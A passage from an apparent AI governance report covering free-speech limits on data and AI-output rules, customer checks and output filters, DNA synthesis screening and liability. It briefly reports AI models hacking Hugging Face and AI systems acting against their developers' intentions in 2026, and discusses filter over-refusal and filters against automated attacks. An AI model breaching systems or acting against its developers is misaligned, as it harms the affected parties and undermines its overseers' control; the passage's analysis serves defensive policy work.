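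Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argues that a longer lead would let American developers make their models safely. She starts with the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but H.R. 8283 would not have prevented it, because the bill places no safety duties on American developers. A developer could use a longer lead to do more testing or to move on to a more powerful model sooner, and only a rule on development would require the testing.

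## When a law may restrict the sale of information

A ban on selling faceprints, a limit on distillation and an export licence requirement for a model's answers all stop someone from passing on information. A seller in the United States can therefore argue that such a rule violates the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. How much the government must prove to defend the rule depends on what the rule is aimed at.

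| What the rule does | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Regulates ordinary business conduct | A rational reason |
| Burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message | A substantial interest, and a burden not much greater than necessary ("intermediate scrutiny") |
| Singles out speech for its subject or message | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it ("strict scrutiny") |

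Advertising usually gets the middle test even when a rule singles it out.

### Why Vermont could not protect its doctors' records

The leading case on selling data is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Pharmacies kept records of which doctor had prescribed which drug, and many sold them to data companies. These companies leased reports to drug makers, whose sales staff used them to choose which doctors to visit and what to say. A 2007 Vermont law prohibited pharmacies from selling the records or allowing their use in marketing, and drug makers from using them in marketing, unless the doctor consented.

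Researchers, insurers, journalists and the state could still use the records. Vermont had also set up a programme to tell doctors about cheaper generic drugs, so it could have used the records to argue against the drug makers.

The court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy saw a strong argument that the records were speech, since creating and sharing information generally is. He did not have to decide the point, because Vermont would have lost even if the records were a commodity. He compared the law to one that stopped trade magazines from buying ink, which would target what those magazines print even though ink isn't speech.

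Vermont then had to show that its law directly served a substantial interest and was drawn to serve it. Its privacy argument failed because pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone except marketers. Letting doctors refuse consent did not fix this, because a doctor who refused still could not keep the records from the other users. Vermont also wanted to reduce health costs, but it tried to do so by making salespeople less persuasive, which the court does not accept as a reason to restrict truthful speech.

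Kennedy suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had banned nearly all sales and disclosures, with a few justified exceptions, as federal health privacy law does. A legislature that wants to regulate moderately will tend to ban only the sales that worry it most, but a narrow ban aimed at one kind of speaker is easier to challenge in court than a broad one.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the law only deprived companies of data that could improve their sales messages. He would have treated it as ordinary business regulation.

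The Illinois ban on selling biometric data resembles the law that Kennedy thought might survive, because it applies whatever the buyer wants to say. The Justice Department's Data Security Program looks more like Vermont's law, since it lets an American broker sell the same file to a French company but not to a Chinese one. But Vermont singled out certain buyers because it disliked what drug makers told doctors, while the Justice Department does so because it is worried about spying.

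*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) supports the department's position. The Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but they applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China had nothing to do with what people posted.

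### Clearview's defence in Illinois

Clearview AI argued that, like a search engine, it gathered public photographs and reported which ones matched. In August 2021, Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson of the Cook County Circuit Court held that this argument did not justify dismissing the ACLU's suit. She accepted that the First Amendment applied to Clearview's work, but held that computing a faceprint combined speech with conduct and that Illinois was regulating it for reasons unrelated to any message. She therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

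The law passed that test. Illinois had a substantial interest in its residents' privacy and security, and requiring consent did not restrict Clearview more than necessary. Clearview could still copy and display public photographs, which the law does not cover, and needed permission only to measure the faces in them. A federal judge in Chicago also chose intermediate scrutiny in a related case in 2022.

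This reasoning supports regulating derived data generally, because a state can regulate the computation even when its inputs are public. But Meyerson's ruling concerned making faceprints, not selling them, and binds no other court. The parties settled before any appeal.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

Courts have been cautious about treating a chatbot's output as speech, even though its sentences look more like speech than the list of numbers that makes up a faceprint. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk with artificial characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. The company argued that its users had a right to hear what the characters said.

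In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let the company raise its users' First Amendment rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who could not buy its beer. But users have a right to receive the output only if it is speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining how they were alike, and Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that words assembled by a language model were speech.

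The court declined to decide the question, and its ruling set no precedent that other courts must follow. The case later settled, according to *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) by TechFreedom, a technology policy group. TechFreedom argues that courts should protect AI output even when the facts are tragic, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly protected disturbing speech. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts still had not given definitive guidance.

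Later cases have not filled the gap:

- A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of real people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes his finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), he also held xAI's delay of almost three months in suing against it. The ruling was not a final decision on whether the law is constitutional.
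- A judge ordered Google to defend a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That does not mean Google is liable.
- A widow has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

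A court that wants to protect AI output as speech must still decide whose speech it is, and the model is a poor candidate. In *Miles v. Augusta*, the owners of a "talking" cat named Blackie objected to paying for a business licence. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case* recounts the appeal judges' joke that even if the cat had speech rights, "Blackie can clearly speak for himself." Garcia's lawyers cited the case against Character Technologies to argue that speech requires a person behind it. The company replied that a case about a cat was a poor guide to chatbots.

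The developer is a better candidate for the speaker, because it decides what the model refuses and what tone it takes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same would be true if the company left those choices to a language model. In August 2026 a federal judge in California declined to block a law on personalised feeds for children. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge described such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, distinguishes removing hate speech, which expresses a view, from showing people whatever keeps them watching.

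A chatbot's answer depends on both the developer, who shapes it, and the user, who asks for it. A developer that claims the answer as its own speech has a harder time disowning it when the answer is defamatory.

In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the United States could constrain dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect AI output as the amplified speech of the user. They also think the strongest argument for protection is the listener's right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has applied even to foreign propaganda. Protection seems the most likely outcome for ordinary text. A student who uses a chatbot to draft an essay on tax policy is expressing a view, and a state could hardly ban the essay by regulating the software. The listener's right would matter most when nobody can identify a human speaker.

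### A topic, a service, a buyer or a use

Drafters should therefore assume that courts may treat outputs as speech, and write rules that could survive it. Suppose a legislature is worried about an AI service that infers people's illnesses from their shopping. It could write the rule in several ways:

| Aimed at | Draft rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A topic | No AI system may discuss a person's likely illnesses | Strict scrutiny, which it would probably fail, since a woman could not ask about her father's symptoms |
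| A service | A company needs a person's consent before selling an inference about their health | Intermediate scrutiny, as in the Clearview case; a good chance of surviving |
| A buyer, because of its message | Nobody may sell the inferences to drug advertisers | Probably fails, as in *Sorrell*, if others may buy them |
| A buyer, for security | Nobody may sell the inferences to companies controlled by a hostile government | A good chance of surviving, as in *TikTok* |
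| A use | Insurers may not set premiums with the inferences | Ordinary business regulation |

A law's label does not determine which constitutional test applies. Minnesota's law targets a technology, but Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *strict scrutiny*, a page of posts on free speech cases, that it is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. A legislature also can't avoid strict scrutiny by describing the harm it wants to prevent. AEI's *Denying Everyone's Access to Lawful Speech to Protect a Vulnerable Few* draws this lesson from *NetChoice v. Griffin*, in which a federal judge ruled against an Arkansas social media law.

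Regulating the design of a service is legally safer than regulating its content. Conway let the product liability claims against Character.AI proceed where they concerned design choices such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in the conversations. A rule that required a company to check customers' ages or log requests would similarly apply whatever the subject of the conversation.

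A law against selling some dangerous information, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, has to name the topic, but it could survive a First Amendment challenge if it were narrow. Since 1999, federal law has made it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends it for a violent crime or knows that the student does. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to listed terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, partly because people remained free to speak independently. A sale rule could have similar limits, covering only working instructions sold to buyers whom the seller knows or should know to be dangerous. The "should know" standard goes further than the 1999 law, so a court would examine it closely.

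### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment also limits rules issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the Data Security Program. Congress added the amendment in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It bars the President from using the statute to regulate trade in "informational materials", directly or indirectly. These include books, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds in any format. Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a way of writing First Amendment values into the law, like the export rules' exclusion for published information.

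Treasury officials have long read the exemption as covering only works that exist when the parties make the deal. Under the sanctions rules, an American may generally import a finished Iranian film but may need a licence to pay for changes to it. Drafters use this distinction to regulate made-to-order services. Dagher says it underlies both the Data Security Program and his proposed ban on custom training data. The Justice Department's rule also limits "informational materials" to expressive works, which leaves out functional data such as location records.

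An AI answer fits the service theory well because it does not exist until the customer asks for it. A rule could treat an AI subscription as a service even though a book containing the same sentences would be exempt. A finished data set that a company sells unchanged to every buyer is harder to regulate, and published model weights are harder still.

In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under emergency powers. The government said it was restricting business transactions with TikTok, but the judges found that it was at least indirectly regulating the videos and messages that users exchanged. A court might see a ban on chatbot subscriptions the same way. In its abandoned suit over the June 2026 export order, Legion LegalTech argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials. That argument was harder to make because the Commerce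 Department's export rules rest on a different statute, which the Berman Amendment does not limit. Congress can also avoid the Berman Amendment by passing a new law, though the First Amendment would still apply.

### Licensing models and classifying research

Rules on AI development also raise free-speech problems, mainly when they stop someone from publishing. The older cases concern encryption, which the government once controlled as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and needed an export licence to publish it with a paper explaining it. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that source code was expressive when scientists used it to share ideas. The panel also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked an adequate deadline or court review.

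Other courts gave more weight to what a program does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code was protected but held that judges should consider its function when weighing the government's reasons for controlling it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unscrambling DVDs. The court found that the program was partly speech but that the law targeted its ability to unscramble films.

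Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI and think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not model weights, because nobody exchanges ideas by reading trillions of numbers. They compare weights to object code and say the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code. The judges left that question open, and the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the appeal never reached a final ruling. *Corley* provides a safer argument. Even if publishing weights is partly speech, a government can restrict it because of what the weights let people do, such as run a dangerous model without its safeguards.

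A requirement to get a licence before speaking is a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher classify a requirement that developers get approval before releasing weights or selling access as an administrative prior restraint, and they expect courts to allow it if the procedure is fair. The Supreme Court set the standard in a 1965 case, which required film censors to decide quickly and ensure a prompt ruling by a judge. Senator Schiff's proposed approval system for advanced models would need similar protections. Export licensing has weaker protections because Congress has exempted most of it from ordinary court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

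Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend. Scientists would need permission to publish ideas, which Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. The government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons data as secret. In 1979 a federal judge used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. AI research would be harder to contain because many laboratories could make the same discovery, and its danger is often less immediate than that of a bomb design.

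The speech objection is weakest against rules on training itself, because a company that trains a model in private has not yet communicated anything. Mark and Scher write that approval systems face other obstacles, because agencies need clear authority from Congress and their procedures may be too slow for AI.

Disclosure duties raise the opposite problem because they force companies to speak. xAI challenged a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute usually defends speakers against the government, but its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are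 Built* supports the state and argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about products.

The First Amendment therefore gives lawmakers some reason to prefer controls on training and weights to controls on the content of a model's outputs. This reason does not extend to restricting research papers, even though they also come before the outputs.

### Europe asks about personal data first

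The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both freedom of expression and personal data, and courts balance the two. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to collect, compute or sell data about a person. It may generally process faceprints to identify people only with explicit consent or under a listed exception. The GDPR still protects a photograph that is on a public website.

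Clearview's argument about public photographs therefore did much worse in the EU. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Collecting the fines is difficult because the company has no office in the EU. The AI Act also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures.

The GDPR also covers inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information that could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation deserved the same protection as a direct statement of it. European regulators said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data may contain personal data if people can extract it. A drafter in Europe therefore does not need to show that a sale took place. But data protection law does not cover dangerous outputs that aren't about a particular person, such as attack code.

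### A checklist for drafters

An American legislature can reduce the risk of losing in court by taking these steps:

1. Assume that a court will treat the output as speech. *Garcia* left the question open, so a law that depends on the opposite answer may fail.
2. Regulate a step, such as computing a faceprint or giving access, in preference to a subject. Judge Meyerson let the ACLU's suit against Clearview go ahead on this basis.
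3. Cover all buyers with a few exceptions, or single out buyers for a reason unrelated to what they will say.
4. Keep complaints about anyone's message out of the law's stated findings. Vermont's legislature wrote that the goals of drug marketing often conflicted with those of the state, and the Supreme Court used this against it.
5. Make consent a real choice, so that a person who refuses is protected from nearly every recipient.
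6. If the law must name a dangerous subject, limit it to working instructions or tools and take account of what the seller knows about the buyer.
7. If a developer needs approval before release, write down the criteria, set a short deadline and provide quick review by a judge.
8. Under emergency powers, regulate made-to-order services and leave finished works alone. Ask Congress for a new statute if that is not enough.
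9. Restrict the release of dangerous weights before restricting the publication of research, and explain the restriction by what the weights can do.

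## Checking buyers and outputs at scale

Even a rule that survives in court depends on sellers to carry it out. A company that sells access to a model has to decide who may buy access and which answers it may send them. For a busy chatbot, the company has to make more than a thousand decisions about answers every second.

### Finding out who the buyer is

A know-your-customer duty legally requires a seller to find out who the buyer is and what the purchase is for. Banks have such duties to prevent money laundering, and several proposals would extend them to companies that rent out computing power. Under the proposal in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a cloud company would ask for the customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that the company would log what customers do, report suspicious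 activity and let regulators inspect its records. Rules aimed at foreign buyers, such as the Data Security Program or the June order on Anthropic, also require the seller to know the customer's location or nationality.

How hard it is to check buyers and outputs depends on how many customers the seller has. The table compares two imaginary companies, one selling made-to-order training data to 20 developers and the other running a chatbot with 500 million users.

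| What to check | Data company with 20 customers | Chatbot with 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company registration and a signed contract | Usually an email address, a phone number or a payment card |
| Ownership | Staff can trace the parent company | A front company can open an ordinary account |
| Location | Delivery address and site visits | An internet address, which users can disguise |
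| Purpose | Staff can ask, and the order itself gives evidence | Users can type anything, so the requests are the best evidence |

If the data company spent 40 hours on each customer, it would need 800 hours, or one employee for about five months. Even at two minutes per user, the chatbot company would need nearly 17 million hours, or more than 8,000 employees for a year. Software could do most of that work, but the company would then hold identity documents for hundreds of millions of people, which thieves would want. If it checked faces against passports, it would also need a written release from each user in Illinois under the state's biometric privacy act.

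Today's checks fall well short of this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service as of May. All four link requests to accounts, but Ansari does not count this as the full customer check a regulator would expect. OpenAI raises customers' limits as their total payments grow from $5 to $1,000, which shows that they can pay but not who they are. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents in some circumstances.

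Regulation could therefore require full checks only for customers who want access to a risky capability or a very large volume of outputs. For example, anyone could ask a chatbot about biology, but only a verified laboratory could use a version with fewer restrictions on work with dangerous viruses. This would reduce the number of checks from hundreds of millions to perhaps thousands.

Even a careful check of buyers has limits, because a customer refused by one company can try another or spread its use across several. For cloud computing, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a partial remedy, in which each provider counts a customer's use of chips and raises a warning as the total approaches a legal limit, without reading the customer's data. That may help to spot a large training run, but not a single dangerous question, which uses almost no computing. Confirming a customer's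 identity also doesn't show what they will ask later, so the seller has to check the answers too.

### What a filter gets wrong

An output filter is a program that reads each answer, and often the request, and estimates how likely the answer is to fall into a forbidden category. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the filter blocks the answer. Lowering the threshold blocks more forbidden answers but also more harmless ones.

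A law that simply required "output filtering" would mean something different at each of the four companies. Amazon sells filters that its customers configure. Google lets customers choose how strict some of its filters are. OpenAI offers a free filter that developers can run on their applications' answers, and Anthropic applies its usage policy on its own servers. The drafter has to specify who runs the filter and whether a customer may loosen it.

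Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot answers 100 million requests a day and that a sale rule covers one answer in a million, perhaps because that answer contains working instructions for a weapon. That makes 100 covered answers a day. A filter that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would catch 95 covered answers and miss 5, but it would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

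| Illustrative filter | Caught a day | Missed a day | False alarms a day | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| The first filter, then a second check that keeps 95% of correct flags and clears 99% of false ones | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

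A better catch rate barely changes the number of false alarms, because almost all the answers are harmless. For people to review the flags, the false alarm rate has to fall about a hundredfold. The second check in the last row achieves this with existing accuracy, but it doubles the number of covered answers that get through. That may be acceptable for advice on evading a minor export rule, but not for instructions that could kill thousands of people. For those, the seller should accept more false alarms.

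The illustrative rates are close to those one company has measured. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a filter had cut the success rate of automated attacks on its model from 86 to 4.4 per cent. In a sample of ordinary conversations, the model refused an additional 0.38 per cent of requests. At 100 million requests a day, that would be 380,000 extra refusals.

The burden of a false alarm depends on how the company responds. If the chatbot just declines to answer, users have to rephrase about one harmless question in a thousand, and the company needs no reviewers. Chemists and security engineers would see far more refusals than people asking for recipes, though. If the company also reports users to the government or closes their accounts, somebody should read the conversation first. At five minutes each, reviewing 100,000 flags a day would take more than 8,000 hours, or about 1,000 reviewers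 working eight-hour shifts. At $40 an hour, this would cost about $120 million a year. If each flag needed two hours from a specialist in export law, the company would need 25,000 specialists at work every day.

Reviewers would also read roughly 36 million harmless conversations a year, some of them about illness, divorce or legal trouble. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests looks legally closer to intercepting communications than to checking financial transactions, and that it is unsettled how much of it privacy law allows. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) expresses doubt that cloud companies could lawfully and affordably monitor content on the necessary scale, even with privacy-protecting techniques.

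The seller can reduce both problems by judging accounts as well as individual answers. In the example, an honest user who makes 20 requests a day triggers a false alarm about once in 50 days. Ten flags in an afternoon are therefore very unlikely to be chance, although the user might be a toxicologist with a legitimate reason for asking. Judging accounts also helps the seller stop users who keep trying. If every attempt had a separate 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, a user who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after several flags prevents this only if the user can't open another, so checking buyers makes the filter more effective.

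Inspectors need records to tell whether any of this is happening. Just Security notes that a foreign agent who questions a public chatbot leaves little evidence that anyone outside the company could find, unlike one who smuggles documents or meets a source. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to store nothing. Google keeps similar logs for 60 or 90 days. The Data Security Program requires records to be kept for ten years. Keeping every conversation that long would build up a huge store of private material, but a seller could keep flagged conversations for years and delete the rest.

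### Which measures are ready

Ansari rated 20 measures for governing AI while people are using it, as opposed to while developers are training it.

| Rating | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | 15 | Metering requests, identifying accounts, filtering answers, limiting the rate of requests, suspending customers |
| About 2 to 3 years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware that an approved system handled the request |
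| About 5 to 10 years away | 2 | A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

These ratings show whether companies already sell the underlying technology, not whether it would satisfy a regulator. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person who rated seven of the measures agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. Protection weakens quickly as the opponent becomes more capable. Thirteen of the 20 measures work adequately against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable one, and three against a user with the resources of a state. None works adequately against a hostile state that runs the model itself.

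All the ratings are for models that commercial companies host. Ansari did not rate open-weight models separately and treats them as a gap in coverage, because most of the measures need a company between the model and the user. A rule on selling access has the same gap, but its size depends on where someone runs the downloaded weights:

- **On a service that sells answers from an open-weight model.** This service is a seller, and the law can require it to check buyers and filter answers. The filter should be separate from the model, because further training can remove a model's own refusals but cannot switch off a program that the service controls.
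- **On a rented server.** The cloud company knows the customer and how much computing it uses, but does not normally see the requests or the answers.
- **On the user's own computer.** Nobody sells anything when the model answers, so no seller can refuse the user, keep a log or pay a fine.

In the last case, Ansari would fall back on controls over the chips. That may work for a very large model that needs a data centre, but it does little about a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, which millions of people already own.

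### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Some harms that begin with a downloaded model still require a seller outside the AI business. A model may help design a dangerous virus, but somebody has to physically make it. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, and those companies can check what they are making and for whom.

Companies that screen their orders use two steps. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order the sequence, since vaccine researchers often do. The company can refuse the order or report it to the authorities. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the customer check costs about £0.95 per order for longer sequences, a major reason more companies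 do not screen. At the same price, checking 500 million chatbot users once would cost £475 million.

A DNA company also has much more time to check a customer than a chatbot provider does. An employee can telephone the customer's university before the company ships an order, whereas a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds.

In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary until recently. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes it a condition of federal research money. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the rules. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, and the policy will be in full force by October 2027. Suppliers must screen orders with tools that the National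 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

NIST will also test suppliers and tools by posing as an attacker, and an AI regulator could use the same method. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that suppliers previously vouched for themselves, as companies that filter AI outputs mostly still do.

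The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the laboratory. Much as with open-weight models, their owners no longer need to order from anyone. The policy therefore requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised. This would be harder to do with model weights, because users can change the software, while a synthesiser's maker controls much of its hardware. As with weights, the rule comes too late for what people already have. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article based on a report in *Science*, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall's concern that older machines remain in use. The policy only encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins. Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

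Private laboratories without federal money can still buy from any supplier. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a future administration could rewrite the policy. NIST's duties also depend on funding, and the bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that this funding was uncertain.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would require screening by law. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesisers to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would write the rules within a year and test companies at random intervals. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $750,000, and individuals up to $500,000. Trusted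 institutions could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would need no customer check. The bill would also let companies share information about suspicious orders through a central system that protects customers' privacy, so that buyers could not avoid notice by using several suppliers. AI developers have no comparable system for sharing information about suspicious requests.

Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA companies Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's backers. Companies that already screen orders have an obvious reason to want their competitors to bear the same costs. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies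 would bear little of the cost, but their support is sensible because a check on DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used.

### What DNA screening misses

The screening software performs well on known dangers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a test in which NIST sent developers a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and classified more than 97 per cent of all the sequences correctly. Many of the disagreements came from different definitions of a dangerous sequence. A test like this cannot show how many false alarms a company would get in practice, because dangerous sequences are much rarer in real orders than in a test set.

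Companies did much worse in a 2024 test of the whole process. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that researchers placed disguised orders related to a dangerous virus, and 36 of 38 companies filled them. The industry's main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It said its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The objection is fair, since customer checks are supposed to treat a known laboratory differently from a stranger. But it means that the safeguard relied heavily on the customer's reputation, which an insider or someone using a stolen account could exploit.

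AI may also weaken the screening software. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that current tools mostly check whether a sequence resembles known dangers. They can flag harmless sequences from a regulated organism and miss a harmful one that resembles nothing on the list. Researchers are working on tools that predict what a sequence does, and S. 3741 would have NIST develop prototypes. A filter that checks AI outputs for forbidden phrases has the same weakness, so a rule on selling AI outputs should define the answers it covers by what they let someone do.

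Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. A regulator that tests AI filters would have the same reason to keep each company's results confidential.

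### Who pays when a check fails

Export law already penalizes some sellers for mistakes. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that companies need screening to comply with export controls in more than 50 countries, and that in most places these controls are the main means of enforcement. A DNA company faces a penalty only if regulators find that it sent dangerous material abroad without the right licence.

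Civil liability under US export law is strict, so even a careful AI company can owe a penalty for a covered answer that its filter misses. The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. In the illustrative chatbot example, the filter missed five covered answers a day, or 1,825 a year. If every one were an unlicensed export and the government demanded $300,000 for each, the company would owe almost $550 million a year, even though its filter caught 95 per cent of covered answers.

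Liability of this kind gives the seller a strong reason to catch covered answers but does not penalize it for refusing harmless ones, so it may block whole subjects. According to Just Security, a standard of zero failures is probably unachievable. The law could therefore reduce the penalty for a company that passed independent tests, kept its records and reported its own mistakes. It should then also limit false alarms, or companies could pass the tests by refusing too much.

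The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make sellers of software liable to people injured by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses, and businesses cannot claim under it.

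A chatbot is defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect, taking account of foreseeable misuse, so a harmful answer that its filter missed does not automatically make it defective. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Filter tests and safety records will therefore matter in private lawsuits as well as inspections. If a defect and a criminal's act together cause the injury, the company still owes the victim full compensation.

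How the directive will apply to an AI's answers is less certain. Its introductory text says that information is not a product, and gives the contents of e-books as an example, so a developer could argue that bad advice from a chatbot is only information. The victim could reply that the defect is in the software that generated the advice. Courts will have to decide, and the victim's argument seems stronger when the software was supposed to block such answers.

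The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model's weights would therefore probably not be liable, but a company that sells a product containing the model can be liable for the model's defects too. Someone harmed by a person who ran the same weights at home can still sue only that person.

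## Which point of control fits which risk

Whether a sale rule, a filter or a lawsuit can prevent a harm depends on how the harm happens. Face search, hacking by customers, biological weapons and foreign military use all involve a transfer at some step, so the chokepoint test can help choose which transfer to control. But an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions may do damage before the company has sold anything, as happened several times in 2026.

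### Face search and mass profiling

Face search and mass profiling both depend on the sale of personal data. A customer pays to search a face database, or an agency buys location records and uses a language model to turn them into profiles.

A rule on the language model would achieve little, because any capable model can summarise records and no developer could remove that ability without ruining the model for honest customers. If an analyst needs two hours to describe one person's movements from the raw records, describing a million people would keep 1,000 analysts busy for a year. At ten cents a person, a model would do it for $100,000. Although the model makes the analysis much cheaper, the agency still can't start without the data, so it would be better to regulate the sale of the data.

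Few companies hold face databases as large as Clearview's, so a rule on sales can target the sellers. It should cover free as well as paid searches, allow only a short list of customers, and let the people in the database sue. It should also require police to get a warrant, because Illinois's exemption for government contractors protects Clearview's remaining market. Location data has many sellers, so a warrant requirement for the agencies that buy it would be easier to enforce than a duty on every broker.

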